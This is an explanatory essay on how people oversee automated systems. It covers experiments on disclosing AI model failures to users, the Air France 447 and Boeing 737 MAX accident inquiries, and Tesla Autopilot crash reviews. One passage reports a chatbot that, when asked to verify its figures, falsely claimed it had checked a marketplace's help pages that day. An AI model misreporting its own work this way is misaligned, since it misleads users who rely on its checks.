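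Takeover experiments seem more likely to overestimate than underestimate how well drivers respond. An experimenter can't wait a year for a failure, so participants typically face their first takeover within an hour or so, and often face several. Zhang and colleagues found that one earlier takeover made the next one faster. Drivers whose cars have worked perfectly for months haven't had that practice.

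Simulator trials are also too expensive for measuring rare lapses. None of Casner's 18 pilots failed in the familiar emergencies, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 15%. Confirming the fuel valve's limit of one missed response in 10,000 would take about 30,000 crews. Akhawe and Felt collected millions of responses because browsers recorded them during ordinary use. Cars and aircraft can similarly record whether people follow a standing instruction, but they can record responses to a sudden failure only when one happens.

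## Experiments on telling users where an AI model fails

A user who knows that an AI model makes mistakes has a harder job than a pilot who knows about the 737 MAX's anti-ice limit. The pilot has only one switch to watch, but the user has to spot wrong answers that look much like right ones.

Suppose a hospital chatbot answers 95% of questions about drug doses correctly but often gets infants' doses wrong. The developer could disclose this in four ways.

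| Kind of disclosure | Example | What the doctor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "This assistant can make mistakes" | Decide which answers to check, and check them |
| Overall accuracy figure | "95% of dosing answers are correct" | The same, with a better idea of how often checking pays |
| Failure description | "Often wrong about doses for infants" | Recognise the case and find the right dose |
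| Signal of doubt | A "low confidence" mark on one answer | Check that answer, and watch for wrong answers without a mark |

### Early experiments

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with help from an automated aid. Students who saw the aid make errors came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. So a disclosure meant to make users careful can instead make them less careful.

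*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people learn an AI's failure pattern from experience. In a paid online game with 25 workers per condition, a simulated AI suggested whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct suggestion, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they bypassed the AI. They could not judge the objects themselves, so they had to learn when the AI failed, for instance on small circles.

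Workers learned simple patterns over time, but did worse when there were two patterns or when the objects had more features. In the hardest condition, the AI was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others, and the share of workers making the better choice stayed near half. The feedback was hard to interpret because accepting a suggestion outside the pattern earned only 1 cent on average. A pedestrian detector that misses many people in costumes and a few in ordinary coats would likewise make errors both inside and outside the pattern. The researchers excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers, so ordinary users would probably learn less.

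A developer can instead describe the pattern in the AI's errors to users. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave 225 online participants 30 items each from one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. One group worked alone, and a second saw suggestions from a mock AI, which the researchers described as 90% accurate. A third group saw the suggestions and also a note whenever an item belonged to a type on which the AI did badly.

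On reviews and birds, people with the notes did better than people without AI, but not significantly better overall than people who had the AI without notes. The notes covered six types of item and clearly helped on one, a pair of similar woodpeckers. People who had only the AI's suggestion and the 90% accuracy figure identified these woodpeckers less accurately than people working alone, and the notes removed that loss. An overall accuracy figure can therefore be a poor guide where the model is weak.

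The notes about reviews did not help people catch the AI's errors, probably because people can hardly recognise fake reviews. Participants without AI got only 56% right, when guessing would give 50%. Participants could tell the woodpeckers apart, so they could replace the AI's wrong answers with better ones.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, trained people to decide when to use an AI's answer. The first task was finding traffic lights in blurred photographs, with 50 participants per condition. Everyone received a card with the AI's accuracy overall and for several kinds of image, such as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights. With only the card, people using the AI scored 77.2%, about the same as the 78.5% they scored without it. Another group also practised on example images, and after each one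 received feedback and an explanation of the wider type it belonged to. This group scored 82.6%, so the practice seems to have helped where the card alone did not.

The training had no effect on the second task, which used multiple-choice questions with answers from the language model GPT-3.5. Participants scored 74.4% with the training and 75.0% without it.

### Disclaimers and checking

Many users of current models already believe that AI makes mistakes, which is the point of a general disclaimer. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, 70% of whom thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking its output said they do so at least some of the time. Respondents disliked general warnings and preferred prompts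 to check results, although a survey can't show which works better.

Observed behaviour is less encouraging than these answers. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied beginners who made charts with ChatGPT. One participant said ChatGPT can "always get small things wrong", but participants rarely checked its charts and gave them an average satisfaction rating of 3.9 out of 5.

Disclaimers may still have some effect. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a disclaimer that stayed on the screen with two alternatives, highlighting uncertain words and removing the model's direct answer. The disclaimer did best. It improved people's decisions about when to rely on the model without taking much extra time, but only on one of two tasks, questions from a law school admission test. The alternatives reduced reliance on wrong advice but took more time and did not improve people's decisions overall. *The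 Transparency Trap* (2026) concludes that disclaimers did not work even on its 52 respondents, who were mostly young, educated and technically literate. Its evidence is weaker because respondents only rated their own trust and the study did not measure whether they had read the disclaimer.

A disclaimer that makes people check an answer helps only if their checking catches errors. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), 22 people each did four search tasks, and the correlation between trying to verify an answer and getting it right was only 0.03. The study could have missed a modest benefit from checking, since it covered only 88 sessions and people may check more often when a question is hard.

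*Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested warnings about specific claims, describes one way that checking fails. A chatbot had given a participant detailed figures for an online marketplace's seller fees. When the participant asked the same chatbot to verify them, it replied that it had checked the marketplace's help pages that day, which it had no means of doing. A second warning exposed this false claim. Knowing more about chatbots seems to help. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants with more chatbot literacy did better when the chatbot's answer was wrong, while those who trusted it more did worse.

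### Signals of doubt

A signal on each answer could show users where to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested this in a large experiment that showed the model's uncertainty about individual words, relations within the answer, or the answer as a whole. Marking words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. This may be because people treated unmarked words as confirmed.

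Marks on relations did not increase agreement, but people who saw them clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They also reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. This is a risk for a developer who counts on users to check answers independently, because users may treat the marks as a check that someone has already done.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which numerical confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. If 100 answers each carry an accurate score of 80%, the user knows that about 20 are wrong but not which ones.

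Models also state wrong answers confidently. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65% of confidently worded answers. It combined this rate with how often each model was confidently wrong, and estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer at nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages are probably out of date because better models are now available, but a model's expressions of doubt still can't warn users about errors it states confidently.

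### Doctors and apparent evidence

Doctors might do better than online participants because they can judge the evidence behind an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians with CORA, a system that cites medical sources for its answers. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers, judged whether the cited sources supported them, and could change their own answers.

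The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Citations were a useful signal on average, since CORA was right 93% of the time when most raters found a supporting source and 66% when they did not. The results look different when CORA's right and wrong answers are analyzed separately.

| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source did |
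|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A missing citation worked well as a warning. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own right answer about two-thirds of the time. The numbers in the second row are small. The citations also may not have caused all of the difference, because physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more willing to accept that its sources supported it.

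Experience only partly protects users from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Explanations may not solve this. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate even with visual explanations.

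None of these experiments taught doctors beforehand which cases the model gets wrong, so there is little direct evidence on whether the list of known limitations that the FDA recommends for AI device labels would help doctors.

### When a person and a model do worse than one of them

Users have to correct the model's errors without changing its right answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right. A doctor who corrects four of its ten errors but replaces eight of its right answers with wrong ones lowers the number of correct diagnoses to 86.

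Such losses are common in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did better than either alone when the person was stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The woodpecker result fits this pattern, because people were better than the AI on those birds.

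The same researchers have since built a version for generative AI that updates itself. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain mistakes. The overall pattern is still fairly convincing because it agrees with the earlier analysis.

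Trials with doctors are also consistent with this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

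Human review may still be useful when the model is stronger. An average score counts all errors equally, so a doctor who lowers it slightly may be worth having if the doctor catches the fatal errors. But a developer who relies on users to make up for a known defect needs users who do better than the model in the cases where it fails. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests sending infants' doses to a pharmacist instead of asking doctors to review every answer.

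### Recognising the case

A failure description helps only if the user notices that a case fits it. In an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues with an artificial model, only half of the participants who went through training could then accurately describe where the model failed. Participants who could describe the failures did significantly better on the task.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues looked again at the multiple-choice questions on which training had failed to raise scores. They asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen got better at predicting its failures, and the average effect was large, but the results varied greatly by subject.

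| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People improved mostly on subjects that the descriptions named. Where they got worse, they seem to have matched questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. The experiment had no untaught comparison group, and the participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. It probably still shows that people can learn failure descriptions and can misapply them.

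The earlier training did not raise scores, partly because people answering those questions without AI got only 53% right. Someone who correctly decided not to trust the model often had no better answer. The hospital's doctors would be better off if they could look up an infant's dose in a reliable reference.

Even a user who recognises every described case can catch only the errors that the descriptions cover. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem on which a model failed at least a third of the time, excluding one extreme type. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. Describing types with lower error rates would cover more errors but also turn users away from more right answers. If this comparison is typical, developers of better models will have fewer failures they can usefully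 describe.

### When an update makes the description false

A user who learned GPT-3.5's five weak types and then switched to GPT-4o would have been wrong about at least four of them. Such outdated knowledge mainly wastes effort, because the user avoids a model that now works.

Retraining often creates new errors in places that users have learned to trust, and these are more dangerous than errors users already know about. Suppose a chatbot gets ten doses in 100 wrong, all for infants, and doctors who know this catch all ten. An update cuts the errors to four, but all four are now doses for pregnant patients, which doctors have learned not to check. The model's accuracy has risen from 90% to 96%, but four wrong doses now reach patients instead of none. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues found in an earlier study that an update that made the AI more accurate could still make people working with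 it perform worse.

Cabrera and colleagues suggest giving users new descriptions with each update, but learning them takes time. Stringham's participants needed up to 75 minutes for the teaching and the two tests, which few people would repeat for every new version of a chatbot. A note that appears on the affected cases, like the one about woodpeckers, is easier to keep current because the developer can replace it along with the model, but the software must be able to recognise those cases.

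### From paid tasks to work where errors injure people

Some features of online experiments probably make participants perform worse than professionals would. Doctors and pilots know their work better than crowdworkers know these tasks, and they have much more to lose from a mistake. Cabrera's participants received $2 for about 15 minutes of work and no bonus for accuracy, so they had little reason to think hard about a bird that was difficult to identify. In a pilot with six crowdworkers, Stringham and colleagues trusted only two to have understood the task. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did.

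The experiments also made errors easier to catch than they would be in practice. The mock AI in Cabrera's experiment was wrong on eight of 30 items, which would keep most people alert. A user who meets one error in 1,000 answers has much less reason to keep looking, and *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that a model's high accuracy can make people more likely to accept its errors. Participants also used the descriptions within minutes of reading them, or while they were on the screen, whereas a doctor may not meet a relevant case until months after reading a label.

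The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how many errors users would catch at work. The reasons disclosure failed are more likely to apply there. Professionals also have to recognise a case where the model fails and have a better answer available. Even the physicians in one experiment gave up right answers for well-cited wrong ones, although that experiment used exam-style questions and involved no patients. A hospital could run a more realistic test by adding a few known wrong answers to a chatbot's training version and counting how many its doctors catch months after reading the label.

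## What the Air France 447 and Boeing 737 MAX inquiries found

Accident investigators can study how crews cope with a defect when people are in danger. Researchers can stage a stall in a simulator, but they can't put passengers at risk. Investigators use flight recorders to work out what the aircraft did, what the pilots said and how they moved the controls, so they can show that an assumption about pilots was false on that flight. They can't tell from one crash how often the assumption is false, because crews who cope may report little or nothing. They also can't repeat the flight with a better sensor or a different crew.

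Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Airbus and Boeing had both rated the failures that started these accidents as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because they expected pilots to handle them.

### An optional repair and a procedure crews did not use

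Flight 447 was an Airbus A330, which measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. At high altitude, ice crystals can temporarily block the probes, which makes the speed readings wrong and usually disconnects the autopilot. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes 13 earlier cases. The longest continuous loss of valid readings among them was 3 minutes 20 seconds.

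Airbus and the regulators had known about the defect for years. In 2001 the French regulator ordered airlines to replace the A330's original probes. The aircraft that crashed had one of the permitted replacements, made by Thales. In September 2007 Airbus recommended a newer Thales model, which it described as better in severe icing, but airlines did not have to fit it. Airbus dropped the icing claim from its recommendation in November 2008. Three months later, Thales found that the newer model performed better in the icing conditions it could test, although no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft meets at altitude.

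Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines reported 16 incidents to Airbus, nine of them in 2008, in which water or ice had probably blocked at least two probes. Airbus kept the "major" rating, which it had based on crews having a procedure and training. Under that rating, Airbus did not have to notify EASA of the incidents, so relying on pilots also deprived the regulator of evidence about whether they were coping. From November 2005, EASA heard of no new cases on Airbus's long-range aircraft until September 2008, when the French regulator forwarded a letter from Air Caraïbes, which had had two incidents and was replacing the probes on all its A330s.

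The French regulator asked whether EASA would make the newer probes compulsory. Airbus and EASA reviewed the incidents in December 2008 and could not explain the sudden increase. On 30 March 2009, EASA replied that it still rated the problem "major" and saw no need to require the change. Air France began replacing its probes in April. It finished the first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash, and the rest by 11 June.

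That speed makes the earlier delay look bad, but it doesn't prove that the newer probes would have saved flight 447. After the crash, EASA banned the older Thales model from A330s and A340s and allowed only one of the newer Thales probes per aircraft, so it evidently did not trust them in all three positions.

The crew procedure for flying without a speed reading was sound in principle, because an aircraft held at a known pitch and engine power flies at a roughly known speed. Pilots had to memorise the first steps, which included switching off the automatic thrust and the flight directors (display bars that show how to steer) and setting a specified pitch and power.

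The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 earlier crews had applied this procedure. Four of the crews did not correctly identify the problem. Investigators also compared accounts from 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13, and found that crews rarely called for the procedure. Some couldn't decide which procedure fitted so many warnings, and others did not think this one applied. Many did not believe the stall warning.

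All 13 aircraft nevertheless stayed within their safe limits, because the pilots held a steady attitude or descended. Thirteen safe outcomes are too few to show that the reliance on crews was working. Even if the 13 were a fair sample, their outcomes are consistent with as many as one crew in five losing control, at 95% confidence.

A flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003 was a clearer warning. After at least two probes iced up on an A330, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the control would go. They set off the stall warning several times and responded by pushing the nose down hard. During the four-minute sequence, the nose reached 13 degrees above the horizon. The investigators left this flight out of the 13 because they had no crew report, but it shows that the crew of flight 447 were not the first to overreact in this way.

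The BEA reported that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had concentrated on the probes and treated the procedure as covering the remaining risk. They did not notice that crews repeatedly did not use it.

### The minute after the autopilot disconnected

The captain of flight 447 was resting while two co-pilots flew the aircraft at 35,000 feet, at night and in light turbulence. The probes iced up and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rolled to the right, and the co-pilot at the controls corrected the roll but also pulled the nose up sharply. A later simulation indicated that with no pilot input, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

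| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | The stall warning sounded for about a second, then again briefly |
| About 10 seconds | Both co-pilots called out that they had lost their speed readings |
| 18 seconds | The aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returned and sounded for 54 seconds without a break |
| About 90 seconds | The captain came back |
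| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea |

The co-pilots had identified the failure, but neither called for the procedure. They had practised it in a simulator a few months earlier, at low altitude and without any failure messages on the screen. On the flight, the screen filled with messages. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but none of the messages reported this. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight directors disappeared and reappeared several times, and they were indicating a climb when the long stall warning began.

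The other co-pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend, but the correction was too small. He then switched his colleague's speed display to a different source, just before the original became valid again.

Once the aircraft had stalled, the stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the data behind it as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could start the warning again. At least twice, the pilot reacted by raising the nose.

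The investigators could not establish why the pilot flying Air France 447 kept pulling back on the sidestick. He may have been preoccupied with the roll, acting on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, or afraid that the aircraft was flying too fast. The recorders did not store everything on his display, so the investigators had to reconstruct part of what he saw.

The safety model assumes that a crew will first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. The BEA concluded more broadly that a profound surprise can defeat both steps at once, so the procedure gives no protection because the crew never reaches it. The simulator experiments on surprise support this, since pilots who knew a recovery procedure followed it less well when they did not expect to need it.

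The agency also concluded that the crew had not behaved as the "major" rating assumed, and called for more work before anyone confirmed the rating. EASA's test pilots re-evaluated blocked probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed it. This is weak evidence of how airline crews would respond, because the test pilots knew the failure was coming.

Air France could have trained its pilots better. In the summer of 2009 it added a simulator session that covered the loss of speed readings in cruise, flying by hand at high altitude and approaching a stall. The investigators thought the symptoms of unreliable speed were too varied for training to cover them all, but pilots could have practised for the loss of readings in cruise, which had already happened many times.

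### From acquittal to conviction

The French investigators do not assign blame. French criminal courts had to decide whether Airbus and Air France had been negligent and whether this had caused the deaths. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of manslaughter but recognised their civil liability (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*). The court found mistakes but no proof that they had caused the crash.

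The prosecutors had asked for that acquittal but then appealed against it. At the second trial, in late 2025, they argued that the companies had trained crews poorly and failed to follow up earlier incidents. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

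Airbus and Air France had both denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. On the day of the verdict, Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court on legal matters, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. Air France had no immediate reaction. The conviction was therefore not yet final, and any further appeal would be about the law rather than what happened in the cockpit.

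The evidence from earlier flights supports the appeals court on one important point. When crews have repeatedly not used a procedure, another crew's failure to use it is a foreseeable result of relying on it. But the court also held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which is harder to reconcile with the accident inquiry. The investigators listed the pilots' control inputs among the events that led to the crash, and none of the 13 earlier crews had lost control. The court may have meant that only the companies could have acted on the earlier crews' failures beforehand, which is a reasonable basis for legal responsibility even if the pilots' actions were also a cause.

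### How Boeing rated a false activation

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

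MCAS acted on the reading from a single sensor. Pilots could stop it by moving the stabiliser with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches. One faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Two cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, and pilots then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

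The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Boeing had rated a false MCAS activation as "major" in normal flight, even if the function moved the stabiliser as far as it could. It made four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
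- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately relieve any heavy force on the controls, for example by using the trim switches.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. Boeing also tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavier.

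Boeing simulated the trim movement without the sensor fault that could cause it, so the pilots in the test had only one problem to recognise. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and messages that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Testing more crews in the same way would not have shown whether pilots would pick out a moving trim wheel among these other warnings.

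When Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016 to improve its behaviour at lower speeds, pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and the rating did not change.

### Three crews with the same fault

The NTSB compared three flights on which a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The first two used the same Lion Air aircraft, with different crews.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
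|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Response to MCAS | Countered it several times, then used the cutout switches | Countered it more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few inputs | Countered it twice, then used the cutout switches with the nose still heavy |
| Outcome | Landed safely | 189 dead | 157 dead |

The crew that landed safely did not respond as Boeing had assumed either. They countered several nose-down movements before the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off for good. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on using the manual trim wheel. A third pilot was in the cockpit, which may have helped.

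After landing, the captain told an engineer about three warnings. But Indonesia's investigators later found that the crew had not recorded in the aircraft's log that the stick shaker had activated or that they had used the runaway stabiliser procedure. As with the earlier A330 incidents, a crew had coped with the defect, but the people who might have acted on it learned too little from the flight.

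The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It relied on preliminary accident reports, but its criticism of the simulator test does not depend on every detail in them.

### Four months with an instruction

Before the Lion Air crash, pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual. Boeing expected them to treat a false activation like any other runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a general procedure. The crash does not show whether disclosure works, because the crew had no description of a fault that stops and starts again.

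Boeing issued a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. The FAA described the effects of a false sensor reading, including repeated nose-down movements, and instructed pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. A note added that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting the trim off. Neither document named MCAS, but Boeing described the function to airlines a few days later.

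The instruction was an interim measure while Boeing rewrote the software. On 3 December the FAA estimated that leaving the software unrepaired would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. In the analysis, which a House committee made public a year later, the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, apparently because it judged the risk acceptable for the months until the repair.

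The Ethiopian crash happened a little over three months after the forecast, when only a few hundred of the aircraft were in service. Its crew seems to have been the only one to face a false activation after the directive. If 99 crews in 100 would have coped, this one had only a 1% chance of failing. A single case can't establish the true rate, but it makes the FAA's figure look optimistic.

The Ethiopian pilots had evidently taken in part of the instruction, since they discussed the cutout switches and then used them. But they had not first brought the aircraft back into balance, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. At high speed, the force of the air on the tail also makes the manual trim wheel very hard to turn. The recorder data suggest that about half a minute before impact, they turned the trim motor back on, which restored electric trim but also reactivated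 MCAS. They made two brief nose-up inputs, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after this crash and cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS. The new software compares the readings from both sensors and does not act if they differ too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the column. The FAA also required simulator training. The instruction had left the MAX dependent on pilots' reactions, and the redesign removed most of that dependence.

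### Disclosure, training, time and repair

| | Air France 447 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What pilots had been told | That probes could ice up, and what to do | Nothing about MCAS | What a false reading does, and what to do |
| Relevant training | The procedure, at low altitude only | The general procedure for a runaway stabiliser | The same, plus written instructions; no new simulator session required |
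| Time to act | 46 seconds before the long stall warning | More than six minutes of repeated movements | A flight of about six minutes |
| Repair | Newer probes, recommended but optional | None under way | New software in development |

The three flights differ most in disclosure, but the table offers little evidence that disclosure alone was enough. Two of the crews had instructions for the failure they met. The Air France crew never started its procedure, although it was the best established, and the Ethiopian crew was unable to complete its own.

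MCAS kept acting while both MAX crews tried to understand it, so more time did not save them. Their responses also affected how much time they had, because each nose-down movement they did not fully reverse left the aircraft harder to control. The Air France crew likewise stalled their aircraft within a minute of temporarily losing its speed readings. Safety assessors who compare the time available with the time required can miss this if they assume that pilots do nothing harmful while working out what is wrong.

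The two cases call for different judgements because a repair was available only for the Air France aircraft. Airlines could have fitted the newer Thales probes from 2007, though nobody knows how much icing they would have prevented. After the Lion Air crash, the MAX had no finished repair, so the alternative to instructing crews was to ground the fleet. Grounding would have caused great disruption, but the FAA had a forecast of more crashes and no test showing that airline crews could carry out the instruction with all the alerts sounding.

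### Whether better crews would have coped

The journalist and pilot William Langewiesche argued in 2019 that the MAX crashes were mainly failures of airmanship. Evidence supports part of this. A Lion Air crew on an earlier flight landed with the same fault without knowing about MCAS. The Ethiopian crew left the engines at take-off power, so the aircraft sped up and the manual trim wheel became harder to turn. US accident investigators later said, in comments on Ethiopia's final report, that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. The pilots of flight 447 could also have saved their aircraft by holding its attitude steady, as earlier A330 crews had done.

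Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, had tried the MAX failures in a simulator. He told Congress that even knowing what was coming, he could see how crews might run out of time.

Both men may be right about individual crews, but a safety assessment has to cover every crew that will fly the aircraft. Better training would make a repair unnecessary only if it worked for nearly every crew that might face the failure, including tired and inexperienced ones.

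The NTSB made a similar argument about design, noting that experts generally expect a system to limit the consequences of human error. It recommended that Boeing reassess the MAX with all the accompanying alerts taken into account, and that the makers of other US-certified airliners do the same wherever they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also wanted aircraft to show pilots which action to take first when several alerts sound together.

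After flight 447, the French investigators had made a related recommendation that EASA study a dedicated warning to help crews understand such a failure. That recommendation was closed by early February 2019, five weeks before the Ethiopian crash, and EASA's response was rated only "partially adequate".

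## Driver assistance on public roads

Millions of people now drive cars that can steer themselves. This is probably the largest field test of learned components whose makers publish the limits and rely on the user to compensate for them. These drivers need only an ordinary driving licence, whereas airline pilots train for failures of the systems they supervise and usually fly with another pilot.

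### What drivers agree to supervise

These systems steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over when necessary. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Tesla has sold two such systems. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes, turns at junctions and stops at traffic lights. Both use neural networks to interpret camera images.

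Tesla has told drivers in its owner's manuals that Autopilot's steering is for motorways and a fully attentive driver, and that glare, fog, rain and snow can impair the cameras. It has also warned that above about 50 miles an hour, the cruise control may not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially if the car ahead has just moved out of the lane. That warning describes a known defect quite precisely, but to use it, the driver has to spot the stopped vehicle before it is obvious that the car won't brake.

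### Crashes that drivers had time to avoid

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas repeatedly hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot had played no part, or there was too little evidence.

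In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. In another 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery road. In 111, the driver seems to have unknowingly turned off the automatic steering by nudging the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car at speed.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

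| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, nearly twice the average takeover time in the driving experiments, so slow reflexes can't explain most of them. The drivers apparently weren't watching, or didn't realise that the car would not brake. In the 135 incidents for which NHTSA could trace the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

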